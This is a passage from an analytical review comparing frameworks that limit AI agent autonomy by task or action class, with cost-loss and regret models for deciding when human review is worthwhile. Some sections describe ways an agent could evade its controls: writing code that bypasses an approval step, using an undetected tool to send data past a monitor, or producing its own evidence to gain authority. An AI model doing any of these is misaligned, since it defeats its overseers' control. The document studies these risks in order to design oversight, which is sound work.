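The schemes use consequence, criticality, reversibility or "blast radius" (how widely a mistake could do harm) instead of regret. These terms leave out regret's comparison with the best alternative, which matters for work that no person could do. Card-fraud software, for example, has milliseconds to approve or decline a payment. For non-delegability, some schemes bar AI from certain tasks or require a human signature, and others have no equivalent.

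### Consequence, checking and track record

*HAIF*, the framework that has teams keep a register of delegated work, sets out the most explicit route from a task's grade to a limit on autonomy. A team rates each piece of work on four scales:

- *Structure* is how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected output are.
- *Verifiability* is how easily someone can check the result.
- *Consequence* runs from internal errors that the team can correct to errors with legal, financial, safety or reputational effects.
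- *Demonstrated capability* is how well the AI has done this type of task so far, and runs from unproven through emerging and established to mature.

The ratings lead to one of four tiers. At Tier 1, the AI assists a person who does the work. At Tier 2, it produces the output, and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards. At Tier 4, the AI works independently within set parameters, and people handle exceptions and run periodic audits. "AI-restricted" means the team keeps AI out of the task.

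| Structure, verifiability, capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
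| Structure or verifiability low | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Capability unproven | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | AI-restricted |

High-consequence work never rises above Tier 2, however good the AI's record. If the work is also loosely defined or hard to check, the team doesn't use AI for it at all; the framework's examples are security audits and legal review. In practice this comes close to non-delegability, but the reason is the harm an undetected error could do. If a team learned to specify and check security audits reliably, the audits would move to another row of the matrix.

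Teams also use the AI-restricted label to preserve their own skills. They must sometimes work without AI on every type of task they delegate at Tier 2 or above, so that they can still judge the AI's output. A developer might leave unit tests to the AI for several months and then write them by hand for two weeks. Neither regret nor non-delegability quite covers this restriction, because it applies to the same task only some of the time.

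Before the AI moves up a tier, the recommended minimum is three work cycles at Tier 1, five at Tier 2 and eight at Tier 3, with few errors and no critical ones. One critical error is enough to move it down, and any team member can trigger the change without approval.

The matrix covers only 29 of the 36 possible combinations of structure, verifiability and capability. It omits, for example, well-defined, easily checked work with emerging capability. An AI's capability level may rise only on evidence from lower tiers, but an unproven AI is barred from high-consequence tasks, so it has no lower tier in which to produce that evidence for such work. A team would have to test the AI on old cases to which the team already knew the answers, and count the results as evidence.

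The worked example in *HAIF* does not follow the matrix either. A fictional software team rates a script that moves production data as high in consequence, with emerging capability, and places it at Tier 1, but every matrix row that fits those two ratings classifies the task as AI-restricted. The framework's thresholds are reasoned estimates, and nobody has yet tested the framework in the field.

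### Making a task easier to check

That matrix depends heavily on verifiability, which delegators can improve. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule they call "contract-first decomposition", under which a task is delegated only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complicated to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test.

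In the dismissal case, counting an employee's absences would pass this test, but a person would have to decide whether the absences justify dismissal, because that decision would fail the test however finely it was divided. The rule therefore reserves for people some of the same work that an argument for non-delegability would, but only because nobody can check the answer.

Tomašev and colleagues analyse tasks by eleven characteristics, including verifiability, criticality, uncertainty, reversibility, duration, cost, how much sensitive background the agent needs ("contextuality"), and how far success is a matter of preference ("subjectivity"). They do not define fixed task classes or ceilings on autonomy. The delegator sets the autonomy for each delegation and adjusts it as conditions change.

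They also describe a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable tasks of little importance can skip the whole procedure because negotiating and verifying them would take more effort than they are worth. *HAIF* instead requires teams to assign a tier to every item on their list of work. A complexity floor seems sensible for tasks like searching the shared drive, which could take longer to grade than to do.

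### Classes of action

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, grades actions rather than whole tasks. Handling a customer's complaint, for example, may involve reading a file, writing a letter and paying a refund, so a single grade will be too strict for the reading or too lax for the refund. The draft proposes that a financial institution compile a profile of each agent it deploys. The profile states how autonomously the agent works, in what setting, which classes of action it may and may not take, and what controls contain it.

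| Class | Example | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Prepare a memo | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest escalating a case | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
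| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate or create agents | Give another agent credentials | It multiplies what the agent can do |

Judging by actions alone, Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous agent that only reads less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A scale of autonomy would rank them in the opposite order. Access to sensitive data can make even reading dangerous, so the profile records that access separately.

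Reversibility is a rough substitute for regret. Class A7 covers both a birthday greeting and a notice that the bank is closing someone's account. Recommendations in class A4 count as fully reversible, but a recommendation can amount to the decision, as in *SCHUFA*.

The profile deals with part of this problem by grading autonomy on what people actually do. It has five tiers, from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval within a software-enforced boundary. At T2, a person approves every material action. If the approval logs show that people accept proposals by reflex, the agent counts as T3 regardless of its settings.

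A scheme based on actions also has to cover groups of agents. One agent might retrieve data, a second prepare a transaction and a third submit it, so that together they do something none of them is allowed to do alone. Hsu and colleagues want the group's profile to record the class of the agents' combined actions.

The draft doesn't set a maximum tier for any class, and leaves each institution and its regulators to decide what is acceptable. In one example, a bank uses an agent at T2 to work on problem payments. The agent may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but the bank prohibits it from moving funds or contacting anyone outside the bank. The draft does use the phrase "autonomy ceiling", but for the highest tier that a company's agent-building platform can grant to any agent on it.

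The proposal is at an early stage. Its first planned phase is to agree on the vocabulary and test whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. Until that is done, it is hard to say whether two banks would mean the same thing by "A6".

### Where a person has to sign

Reversibility and consequence don't explain why a judge must sign a ruling that any competent clerk could have predicted. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give this kind of requirement a rating of its own. An "anchor" is a point at which trusted information or human judgement enters an autonomous system from outside. To decide where a task needs anchors, Li and colleagues grade it high, medium or low in four respects:

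- *Output verifiability* is how fully someone can check each result.
- *Chain length and irreversibility* is how far errors can spread, and whether anyone can recover from them.
- *Goal contestability* is how much people disagree about what the task should achieve.
- *Accountability weight* is whether the outcome calls for routine accountability, a review within the organisation, or a designated authority who answers for it.

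Tasks fall into five tiers according to their grades. Checking a mathematical proof belongs to Tier 1, where people mainly review the specification beforehand. Sorting online content for review belongs to Tier 2 and needs sampled audits. Long-running agents and self-driving vehicles belong to Tier 3, with checks before irreversible actions and at intervals set by a formula. Tier 4 covers setting goals, such as a research agenda or a curriculum. AI may analyse and advise, but the person or institution in charge keeps the authority to set the goal. Tier 5 covers work such as medical sign-off and judicial decisions, where a human gives final approval if the governing rules require an accountable person.

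One piece of work can fall into several tiers. A coding agent needs Tier 1 checks on whether its program compiles, Tier 2 audits of how the program behaves and Tier 3 checkpoints during a long run. If people still disagree about what the program is for, deciding its purpose belongs to Tier 4. A release that legally requires a signature adds Tier 5. The ceiling therefore has to apply to each stage of the work.

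This scheme comes closest of those published to treating regret and non-delegability separately. It uses irreversibility for regret and accountability weight for non-delegability. The two measures still overlap, because accountability weight can be high either when someone must sign a decision or just when its consequences are serious. Tier 5 also depends on existing rules. Dismissing an employee would probably belong in Tier 5 in California once SB 947 takes effect, but perhaps not in a state without such a law, even though the employee's moral claim to a human decision would be the same in both places.

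For Tier 4, Li and colleagues argue separately that setting a goal requires authority, which people or institutions confer under their rules and which skill alone cannot supply. A perfect agent might draft a better curriculum than a school board could, but the board would still have to adopt it. The claim still allows a lot of automation, since the board could adopt the curriculum once and let an agent run the timetable for years. Li and colleagues accept that the grades are qualitative judgements, and they collected no new data.

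### Grading the whole system

Companies often approve software one system at a time, and two of the schemes fit that practice. In the scheme by Zheng and colleagues, a system's capability limits how high its level can be, and reviewers lower the level until the risk is acceptable. They can go no lower than A1, where the agent does only single, local tasks that a person starts. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the system must be redesigned before anyone uses it.

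Almost everything in the scheme depends on what risk is acceptable, which each company decides in its own risk assessment. The scheme gives more guidance on reversibility. At A3, an action needs a person's approval, a way to return to the previous step, or another means of limiting harm. Zheng and colleagues count an agent's changes to stored code as reversible, but not its commands to an industrial chemical process.

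Here too, accountability limits autonomy: an agent's level of autonomy may not exceed the accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept. On that rule alone, a company willing to answer for automated dismissals could delegate them completely, without giving employees a say. The rule works for regret when the company bears the loss, but not for non-delegability, which often concerns what the organisation owes to someone else.

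There is still a good reason to grade whole systems: agents working together can reach a higher level than any of them reaches alone. In ExxonMobil's sensor-data system, each specialised agent is only at the third of the five capability levels. When asked to find and fix data gaps, the agents can together diagnose the cause and start a repair, which Zheng and colleagues place at the fourth level.

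*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity. A score of 3 on any dimension, or level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, puts the system in Tier 3, the highest risk tier. This rule is meant to stop any number of harmless properties from cancelling out a dangerous one.

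In ARC, autonomy helps determine a system's risk class, and the class determines the controls. A Tier 1 system needs basics such as documentation and audit logs, Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 calls for measures such as third-party validation and sometimes board approval. A company may give a Tier 3 system as much autonomy as it likes, provided it accepts the controls, because ARC doesn't set a ceiling on it.

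Liu and colleagues also average the twelve scores, which they say helps to distinguish low from medium risk. The average can't help with this, because under their own rules a system is low-risk only if every score is 1, and a single 2 already makes the risk medium.

The method puts four of seven typical kinds of agent in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. A tool that only suggests code to a programmer is medium-risk because it keeps some memory during a session and may see confidential code. Agents that make purchases and payments are also medium-risk. A system that only advises people is high-risk because it may handle regulated data.

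The result for payment agents conflicts with the scoring rules. Full authority to carry out transactions should score 3, but the example gives these agents a 1, the score for systems that only read or advise. It also treats their actions as fully reversible. Liu and colleagues describe the scores as illustrative and list subjective scoring as a limitation. Other reviewers may well disagree about how to score a payment agent, since even the rubric's designers scored one this low.

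### The six schemes compared

| Scheme | What it classifies | What stands in for regret | Is any class closed to full autonomy, whatever the track record? | Reported validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HAIF* | Tasks | Consequence of error | Yes, all high-consequence tasks | An invented example |
| Agent Reliability Profiles, Hsu and colleagues | Actions of one deployed agent | Reversibility and consequence | No, each institution chooses | None yet; pilots planned |
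| The anchor taxonomy, Li and colleagues | Stages of a task | Chain length and irreversibility | Yes, setting goals and sign-offs that rules reserve for a person | None for the tiers |
| Allowed Autonomy Levels, Zheng and colleagues | Whole systems | The company's own risk assessment | No | Two systems at one company |
| ARC, Liu and colleagues | Whole systems | The highest of twelve scores | No, it sets controls | Illustrative scores |
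| Intelligent AI Delegation, Tomašev and colleagues | Tasks and their parts | Criticality and reversibility | No fixed classes | None; a conceptual proposal |

Validation is the weakest part of all six schemes. Even the ExxonMobil cases show only that reviewers could apply the levels. None of the schemes comes with evidence that agents under its limits caused fewer or smaller failures than agents without them, or that two independent groups of reviewers gave the same task the same class.

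### Releasing a supplier payment

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent matches a £12,000 invoice to the purchase order and delivery record, then releases the payment. It has handled such invoices for a year without a mistake. The next table applies three of the schemes to this case.

| Scheme | Class | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| *HAIF* | High consequence, with the best rating on every other scale | Prepare the payment, but a person reviews it before release (Tier 2) |
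| Hsu and colleagues | A9, an irreversible movement of funds | Whatever the company permits and declares |
| Liu and colleagues | Tier 3 by the rubric, Tier 2 by the example of payment agents | Release it alone, if the company adopts the controls for that tier |

All three schemes can class the payment as serious, but they lead to different restrictions. *HAIF* requires a human review however long the agent's good record. Under the profile, a company could prohibit the action, as the bank in the example does, or allow it at T4 within tested limits. ARC would permit full autonomy with heavier controls. Adding an approval step would lower the autonomy score under ARC, but the payment would stay in Tier 3 because a wire transfer scores 3 for irreversibility, and one score of 3 is enough for that tier.

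The schemes also disagree about smaller payments. *HAIF* might class a £40 stationery bill as medium consequence, so that a proven agent could pay it and people would check only a sample. But the framework also lists financial effects under high consequence, which a cautious team could read as covering every payment. Hsu and colleagues would still put the bill in class A9, and the company would address its size with a control such as a cap on the value of each transaction.

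Paying an ordinary invoice is delegable, so any ceiling here rests on regret, and evidence ought to be able to raise it. A strict cap can still be defended on the grounds that a year without mistakes is weak evidence about rare errors. If the agent had made 400 payments, all correct, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 130, at 95 per cent confidence. If each error lost the full £12,000, that rate would cost an average of about £90 a payment, far more than a few minutes of a clerk's time. After 10,000 correct payments the same calculation gives less than £4, and the case for reviewing every payment becomes much weaker. A permanent cap would need a further reason, such as the possibility that fraudsters will change their methods.

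An invoice with new bank details would look the same whether the supplier or a fraudster had written them. Li and colleagues prove that if two cases leave identical records but need different verdicts, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly, and adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. Their example is a reference in a scientific paper, which can look equally convincing whether or not the cited work exists. A manager who approves the payment after rereading the invoice has the same problem. To find out who wrote the bank details, someone has to call the supplier on a number the company already had, and a scheme that requires only "human approval" may not lead to that call.

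### The case against any fully autonomous agent

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues oppose full autonomy for any class of task. They argue that the risks to people increase as people hand over more control, and that the risks to safety are the most worrying. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. Such a system could override human control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

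Part of the disagreement comes from the definition, since an agent that makes nightly backups with fixed tools can work at level 5 without being fully autonomous in this sense. Most of the schemes also restrict their highest levels. Hsu and colleagues require software to block anything outside a T4 agent's boundary. If the boundary is unspecified, the institution must fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk. At Zheng and colleagues' highest level, agents still operate within policies that people have authorised. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people would ever choose to permit agents that could pursue any sub-goals without checks, since such agents would have to be trusted with moral decisions.

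Mitchell and colleagues' position is also more compatible with class ceilings than it looks, because a ceiling works only if the agent cannot leave its class. If an agent must ask before sending client emails but can write and run any program, it could write one that sends them without asking. Class ceilings therefore need some restriction of the kind Mitchell and colleagues want.

They go further by objecting to development as well as use. Ceilings bind only the organisations that adopt them, and once an unrestricted agent exists, other people can run it without one. A simple prohibition may also be easier to maintain than a set of graded permissions, which a company under pressure can relax one task at a time. Liu and colleagues criticise work of this kind for taking a position without offering a repeatable way to classify agents, but a prohibition needs a clear boundary rather than a detailed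 classification. The wording "beyond constraints set in advance" leaves room for argument about how loose those constraints may be.

The case for class-specific ceilings is that more human involvement doesn't always make an agent safer. Hsu and colleagues note that a well-designed T4 agent, with a tested way of stopping safely, may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on an inattentive person. The card-fraud software is one of their T4 examples, and asking a person to approve each decision would defeat its purpose. The 1980 alarm is limited evidence for human checks, because the people involved could consult other warning systems. Someone with only the faulty display would have been much less useful.

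If risk rose with every increase in autonomy, that would be a reason to lower autonomy at every level, but it wouldn't by itself show why only full autonomy should be prohibited. Such a prohibition would also leave open most of the choices that Feng and colleagues give to developers, including whether a manager may dismiss people by clicking "approve".

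## How formal models turn a class into a ceiling

The published schemes mostly leave it to judgement whether an agent with a good record may release a payment on its own. The short calculation below shows what that judgement depends on and how much evidence should change it. It is an illustration with invented prices, not a published standard.

### When review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the agent gets a task wrong, and L the regret if it does, in dollars. Having a person review the action beforehand costs c and catches a share d of the failures. If the agent acts alone, the average loss is pL. With review, the company pays c every time, and the failures that the reviewer misses still cost (1 − d)pL on average. Acting without review is worthwhile when

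pL ≤ c + (1 − d)pL

which simplifies to

p ≤ c/(dL)

Suppose a review costs $5 of someone's time and catches 60 per cent of failures. The 60 per cent is an assumption, and the real share has to come from studies of reviewers at work.

| Task | Regret if it fails | Highest failure rate for acting alone | Failure-free runs needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client email | $200 | about 4.2% | about 72 |
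| Supplier payment | $20,000 | about 0.042% | about 7,200 |

The last column uses the "rule of three". If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The agent needs 3dL/c failure-free runs to bring 3/n down to the limit, so the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the regret. An assistant that sends 20 emails a day could qualify within a week, while an agent that releases 400 payments a year would need 18 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 114 emails or 11,400 payments.

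The reasoning is much older than AI agents. In its simplest form, review prevents the whole loss and the limit is c/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and cites sources for it going back to 1977. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. It concludes that a single confidence threshold is not generally the best choice for fields whose errors have different consequences, which is the formal case for having risk classes.

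### The reviewer's part in the calculation

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* instead describes the reviewer by the probability r that an item is wrong after review. Review is then worthwhile only if p exceeds r + c/L. The two versions agree if r equals (1 − d)p. But suppose 1 per cent of payments are wrong after review however good the agent is, perhaps because clerks retype account numbers. The limit for payments then rises from 0.042 to 1.025 per cent, because reviewing an agent with an error rate below 1 per cent would add errors. Before setting a ceiling, a company therefore needs to know whether its reviewers introduce errors as well as remove them.

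The catch rate can also change with the workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so a rule that sends more actions to a person lowers the value of each review. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of keeping other work waiting while someone checks a draft. If a backlog raised c from $5 to $15, the limit for emails would rise to 12.5 per cent, although hiring another reviewer might be better.

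*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a team that can review only a fixed number of cases should choose those with the largest expected saving. In the notation above, the saving is dpL − c. It is $115 for a payment that fails 1 per cent of the time and $7 for an email that fails 10 per cent of the time. The reviewer should therefore check the payments first, even though the emails fail ten times as often.

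If tiredness lowered a reviewer's d from 0.6 to 0.2, the permitted failure rate for payments would triple to 0.125 per cent, even though the agent would be no safer. This happens because the formula compares acting alone with acting after review, and poor review makes acting alone look better. The formula can't show that either is acceptable, so a company also has to consider keeping the task away from the agent.

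### Who estimates the failure rate

The rule of three is deliberately pessimistic, since it uses the highest failure rate that is plausible given the record. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends that users who are unsure how well an AI system does a particular task delegate according to an upper bound on its error at that task, rather than a best guess. An agent's accuracy can vary within a class, so seventy-two flawless replies about delivery dates are weak evidence of how well it would answer a legal complaint.

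An agent at level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale works alone until it decides to ask, so it could be left to apply the threshold to each case itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models can do this. Eight models made predictions on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, after reading how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

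The estimates ranged from about 53 per cent to over 100 per cent. An estimate above 100 per cent means that the model would usually escalate even with perfect information. Two models from the same company, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, differed by 38 percentage points. Most models also overestimated their own accuracy. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained another model to write out the expected-loss calculation. It chose correctly in every case but one, which lay exactly on the boundary. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, its share of correct choices fell to about 84 per cent because it made up a figure.

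These were small or older models, and newer ones may be better at judging themselves. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn the calculation more easily than it can supply p. A company should estimate p from its own records and test how often each new model asks for help, even if the class ceiling stays the same.

### Choosing without a failure rate

Sometimes nobody can credibly estimate p, such as when an agent is new. Minimax regret, the rule that made the baker's robot check its cupcakes, doesn't require p because it compares only worst-case regrets. If review catches every failure, the regrets are as follows.

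| Option | Regret if the agent would succeed | Regret if the agent would fail | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0 | L − c | L − c |
| Review first | c | 0 | c |

Review has the smaller worst case whenever L exceeds 2c. If a review costs $5, the rule favors reviewing every task with a regret above $10, including both the email and the payment. The agent's record of success can't change this result, because the rule does not include p. The cost-loss model would give the same result if the agent failed half the time, an assumption far too pessimistic for most software a company would consider using.

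Evidence matters again if the unknown state is the failure rate. Suppose tests have shown that the rate is at most q. Acting alone then has a worst-case regret of dqL − c, which occurs if the rate is q. Reviewing has a worst-case regret of c, which occurs if the agent never fails. Acting alone meets the criterion if q ≤ 2c/(dL), which is twice the earlier limit, so 36 flawless emails or 3,600 flawless payments would be enough. The criterion requires half as much evidence as the threshold, although it sounds more cautious, because it also counts unnecessary reviews as something to regret.

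*Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a principal must decide what an informed but biased agent may choose. Actions and circumstances are numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is the square of the distance between the agent's action and the ideal one. With a bias of b, full delegation has a worst-case regret of b², while always requiring the action 1/2 has a worst-case regret of 1/4. No other fixed set of permitted actions has a lower worst-case regret than the better of these two. This is awkward for graded ceilings, because a partial limit gains nothing in the worst case.

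A random rule can lower the worst-case regret. When the bias is one half, the regret falls from 1/4 to 3/16 if the principal imposes the action 1/4 with probability one-third and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 upwards. Random spot checks are the practical counterpart, but they help little when failures are expensive. For the $200 email, with perfect reviewers, the best random rule would review 97.5 per cent of messages and reduce the worst-case regret from $5 to $4.88.

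### The lower of two limits

The threshold separates level 4, where a person approves the action, from level 5, where nobody does. The same comparison can cover other levels if each has its own cost and catch rate. Suppose that working alongside the agent at level 2 costs $40 a payment and catches 90 per cent of failures. The average cost of a $20,000 payment, including the failures that get through, would be:

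| Failure rate | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60 | $85 | $200 | Level 2 |
| 0.1% | $42 | $13 | $20 | Level 4 |
| 0.01% | $40.20 | $5.80 | $2 | Level 5 |

The cheapest level is the regret limit, and it rises as the agent becomes more reliable. The non-delegability limit is the highest level that still leaves a person with whatever role law or moral argument reserves for them. The ceiling for the class is the lower of the two:

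ceiling = min(regret limit, non-delegability limit)

Reliability appears only in the first term. If an agent improved from the top row of the table to the bottom, the ceiling for payments would rise from level 2 to level 5, because nothing reserves an ordinary payment for a person. If dismissals must stay at level 1, the same improvement would not raise their ceiling. For remote biometric identification, where European law requires two people to confirm a match, better software could raise the ceiling from level 2 to level 4 but no further.

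Taking the lower of two limits is not always enough, and it is safer to read them as requiring the agent to meet the conditions attached to each. Both limits on a payment might be level 4, one because a clerk has to catch errors and the other because a finance director has to authorise the spending. Approval from either person alone would satisfy level 4 but address only one of the reasons for it.

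### Envelopes of authorised action

The delegation envelope in *Toward a Science of Intent* works in this way, by requiring an action to pass several tests together. The agent must have understood the request, relied on permitted evidence, followed a permitted procedure and had the authority to act. Let R(a) be the severity of action a. The agent may take the action alone if

probability that a passes all four tests ≥ α(R(a))

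where the required confidence α never falls as severity rises. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It can put a fare on hold and draft a message about the change. An international trip or a visa problem has to go to a person.

The four tests make high confidence hard to reach. If the agent were 98 per cent sure that an action passed each test, and the tests were independent, it would be only about 92 per cent sure that the action passed all four. To match the threshold for the $20,000 payment, it would need to be about 99.99 per cent sure of each.

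The model can also represent the non-delegability limit. If an organisation's rules reserve dismissals for managers, a dismissal by the agent is certain to fail the authority test, and high confidence about the other three tests cannot make up for that. But the envelope takes the organisation's rules as given, so it cannot show that a rule is fair or should exist. An action can also pass the tests and still turn out badly, as when an agent with full authority rebooks someone onto a flight that is later cancelled. The framework gives no formula for α and reports no data. The cost-loss threshold could supply a first value, as long as whoever sets it also counts failures by agents that had permission.

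### Authority earned under a fixed ceiling

An envelope defines what an agent may do now, but agents acquire new tools and memories after someone has authorised them. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when an old permission should remain valid after such changes. In their model, a user's grant sets a ceiling B, which is a set of permitted effects such as editing files in one folder. The agent's active authority P always lies within B. P can shrink at any time, but it can grow only if the agent meets evidence conditions stated in the grant. Monitoring software removes any part of a proposed increase that lies outside B, and only a new grant from the user can change B itself.

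The grant also lists the changes under which it remains valid. If the agent switches to another provider's model, for instance, the monitor may suspend the grant even though the permitted effects are the same. A change in the task can matter as much. When a coding agent moves from testing a program to releasing it, its next action has much larger consequences, even though its software may be identical.

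Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that the user issued. The proof needs four main assumptions:

- Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
- The monitor's estimate of an action's effects includes everything the action really does.
- An agent that creates another agent gives it no more authority than it has itself.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

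The result follows because an action's real effects lie within its requested effects, which lie within P, which lies within B. The second assumption is the hardest to meet. Suppose an agent may run tests on a company's computer, and someone adds a network tool that the monitor doesn't detect. The agent could then run the tests and send their results to an outside server, even though the monitor approved the action as purely local.

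The evidence conditions protect less than the ceiling does, because an agent may produce the evidence itself, for example by passing tests it helped to write. If an agent can generate the good record that raises it through a series of stages, the security guarantee is only as strong as the highest stage. Zhang and Zhang therefore want increases in dangerous authority to depend on something outside the agent's control, such as an independent audit or a person's signature.

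Reliability can still raise a regret limit if people recalculate the limit between grants, using evidence that the agent did not control, and keep the ceiling fixed while a grant is in force. The model does not help with this calculation, since Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing B.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose rules for promoting and demoting an agent separately for each skill. The agent is promoted only if a person authorises it and the share of outputs needing correction is both low and lower than it was three review periods earlier. The system demotes the agent automatically if quality falls. Read literally, the requirement for a lower share would block an agent that had never needed a correction, because its share could not fall. Weber and Taneja also warn that few corrections may mean the reviewer has stopped looking, and they recommend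 planting known errors to check. Their small pilot used another AI model to judge the quality of outputs and did not test the promotion rules.

Agents also tend to accumulate authority. Once an agent has earned a permission, the evidence for it does not expire, and the software may keep the permission active. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing permissions that the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This reduces the harm from ordinary mistakes but doesn't change the worst case, because the agent can earn the permission back.

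### Minimum Sufficient Oversight

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, starts from a shortage of reviewers. The Minimum Sufficient Oversight Principle is to spend as little on oversight as possible while still meeting a quality target. Let s be the agent's success rate on a kind of task before anyone corrects its work, and x the share of that work that goes to the agent. The model assumes that oversight costs rise with x² and weights them by 1/√(s(1 − s)), a term from statistics that reflects how sharply results distinguish one success rate from another close to it. Minimising the total cost gives

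x proportional to s√(s(1 − s))

up to a cap that depends on the agent's record. The expression is largest when s is 75 per cent. A task at which the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time would therefore get less than a third as large a share as one at which it succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Azevedo explains that review rarely finds errors in very reliable work. That would be a reason to give such work less review, but x is the share that the agent handles, so as a rule for autonomy the formula points the wrong way. It also ignores regret, because a successful email counts for as much towards the target as a successful payment.

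Two other results are more useful for setting ceilings. The first is a check on whether review can meet the target at all. If reviewers catch a share d of errors, the share of outputs they must review is at least

(target − s)/((1 − s)d)

If an agent succeeds 55 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 65 per cent of errors, they must review about 85 per cent of the work to meet a target of 80 per cent. For a target of 90 per cent, the formula gives 120 per cent, which is impossible, so the company would need a better agent, better reviewers or a different division of the task. Unlike the cost-loss threshold, the formula can therefore rule out delegation under the current design.

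The second result concerns what Azevedo calls masking, where corrections hide the agent's own weakness. Suppose an assistant gets 10 per cent of client emails wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those. Then 4 per cent of the emails clients receive are wrong, just under the 4.2 per cent limit in the earlier example. A company that looked only at the emails it had sent might remove the reviewers, which would raise the failure rate to 10 per cent. The p in the threshold must therefore be measured on the agent's work before correction.

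Azevedo also estimates how long an agent can run before people need to intervene, by dividing its margin above the quality target by the rate at which quality declines. In a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items, a margin of 0.064 and a decline of 0.012 per period gave about 5.3 periods. This decline is a reason to give a ceiling an expiry date. The rest of the validation compares the formulas with simulations that share their assumptions, including fixed catch rates and independent errors. Even in those simulations, the estimated times were about 20 per cent too long.

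### A capable agent with different values

The models so far assume that failures are mistakes. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose values may also differ from its principal's. Their paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, appeared at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and that the principal is uncertain about the agent's accuracy, values and reach (the range of decisions open to it).

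To delegate every possible decision to an agent that shares her values, a principal must have "total trust" in it, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she expects the same. If their values may differ, she must also agree with the agent's preferences between actions once she learns what it believes and wants. Few principals could meet these conditions with any agent, which is an argument against removing ceilings altogether.

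Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. The principal can compare how well she would do on the decisions she would face with how well the agent would do on those it would face. In one example, Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes with uncertain contents, and Bob, who shares her beliefs and values, can choose among those three and two better ones. Averaged over the boxes available to each, Alice can expect a payoff of about 0.67 and Bob 1.9, so she should delegate even if he keeps a small fee. Greater reach can also make things worse, since an agent with more tools may do things that its principal could never have done by accident. In terms of the threshold, a new tool can raise L even if p stays the same.

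Another example is meant to show that a misaligned agent can be worth using, but the fee it assumes is too high. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability, so Alice would leave it closed. Bob, who is more averse to risk than she is, learns one amount that is not in the box and then decides for her whether to open it, for a fixed fee of $50. The paper's score favours delegation. Yet the information would be worth only about $29 on average if Bob used it perfectly, and it is worth about $23 given how he uses it, so Alice would lose money. The score is wrong because it evaluates Bob's choices after deducting the fee, and so credits him with avoiding losses that the fee itself creates. With a fee of $20, the example would show that a misaligned agent can be worth using.

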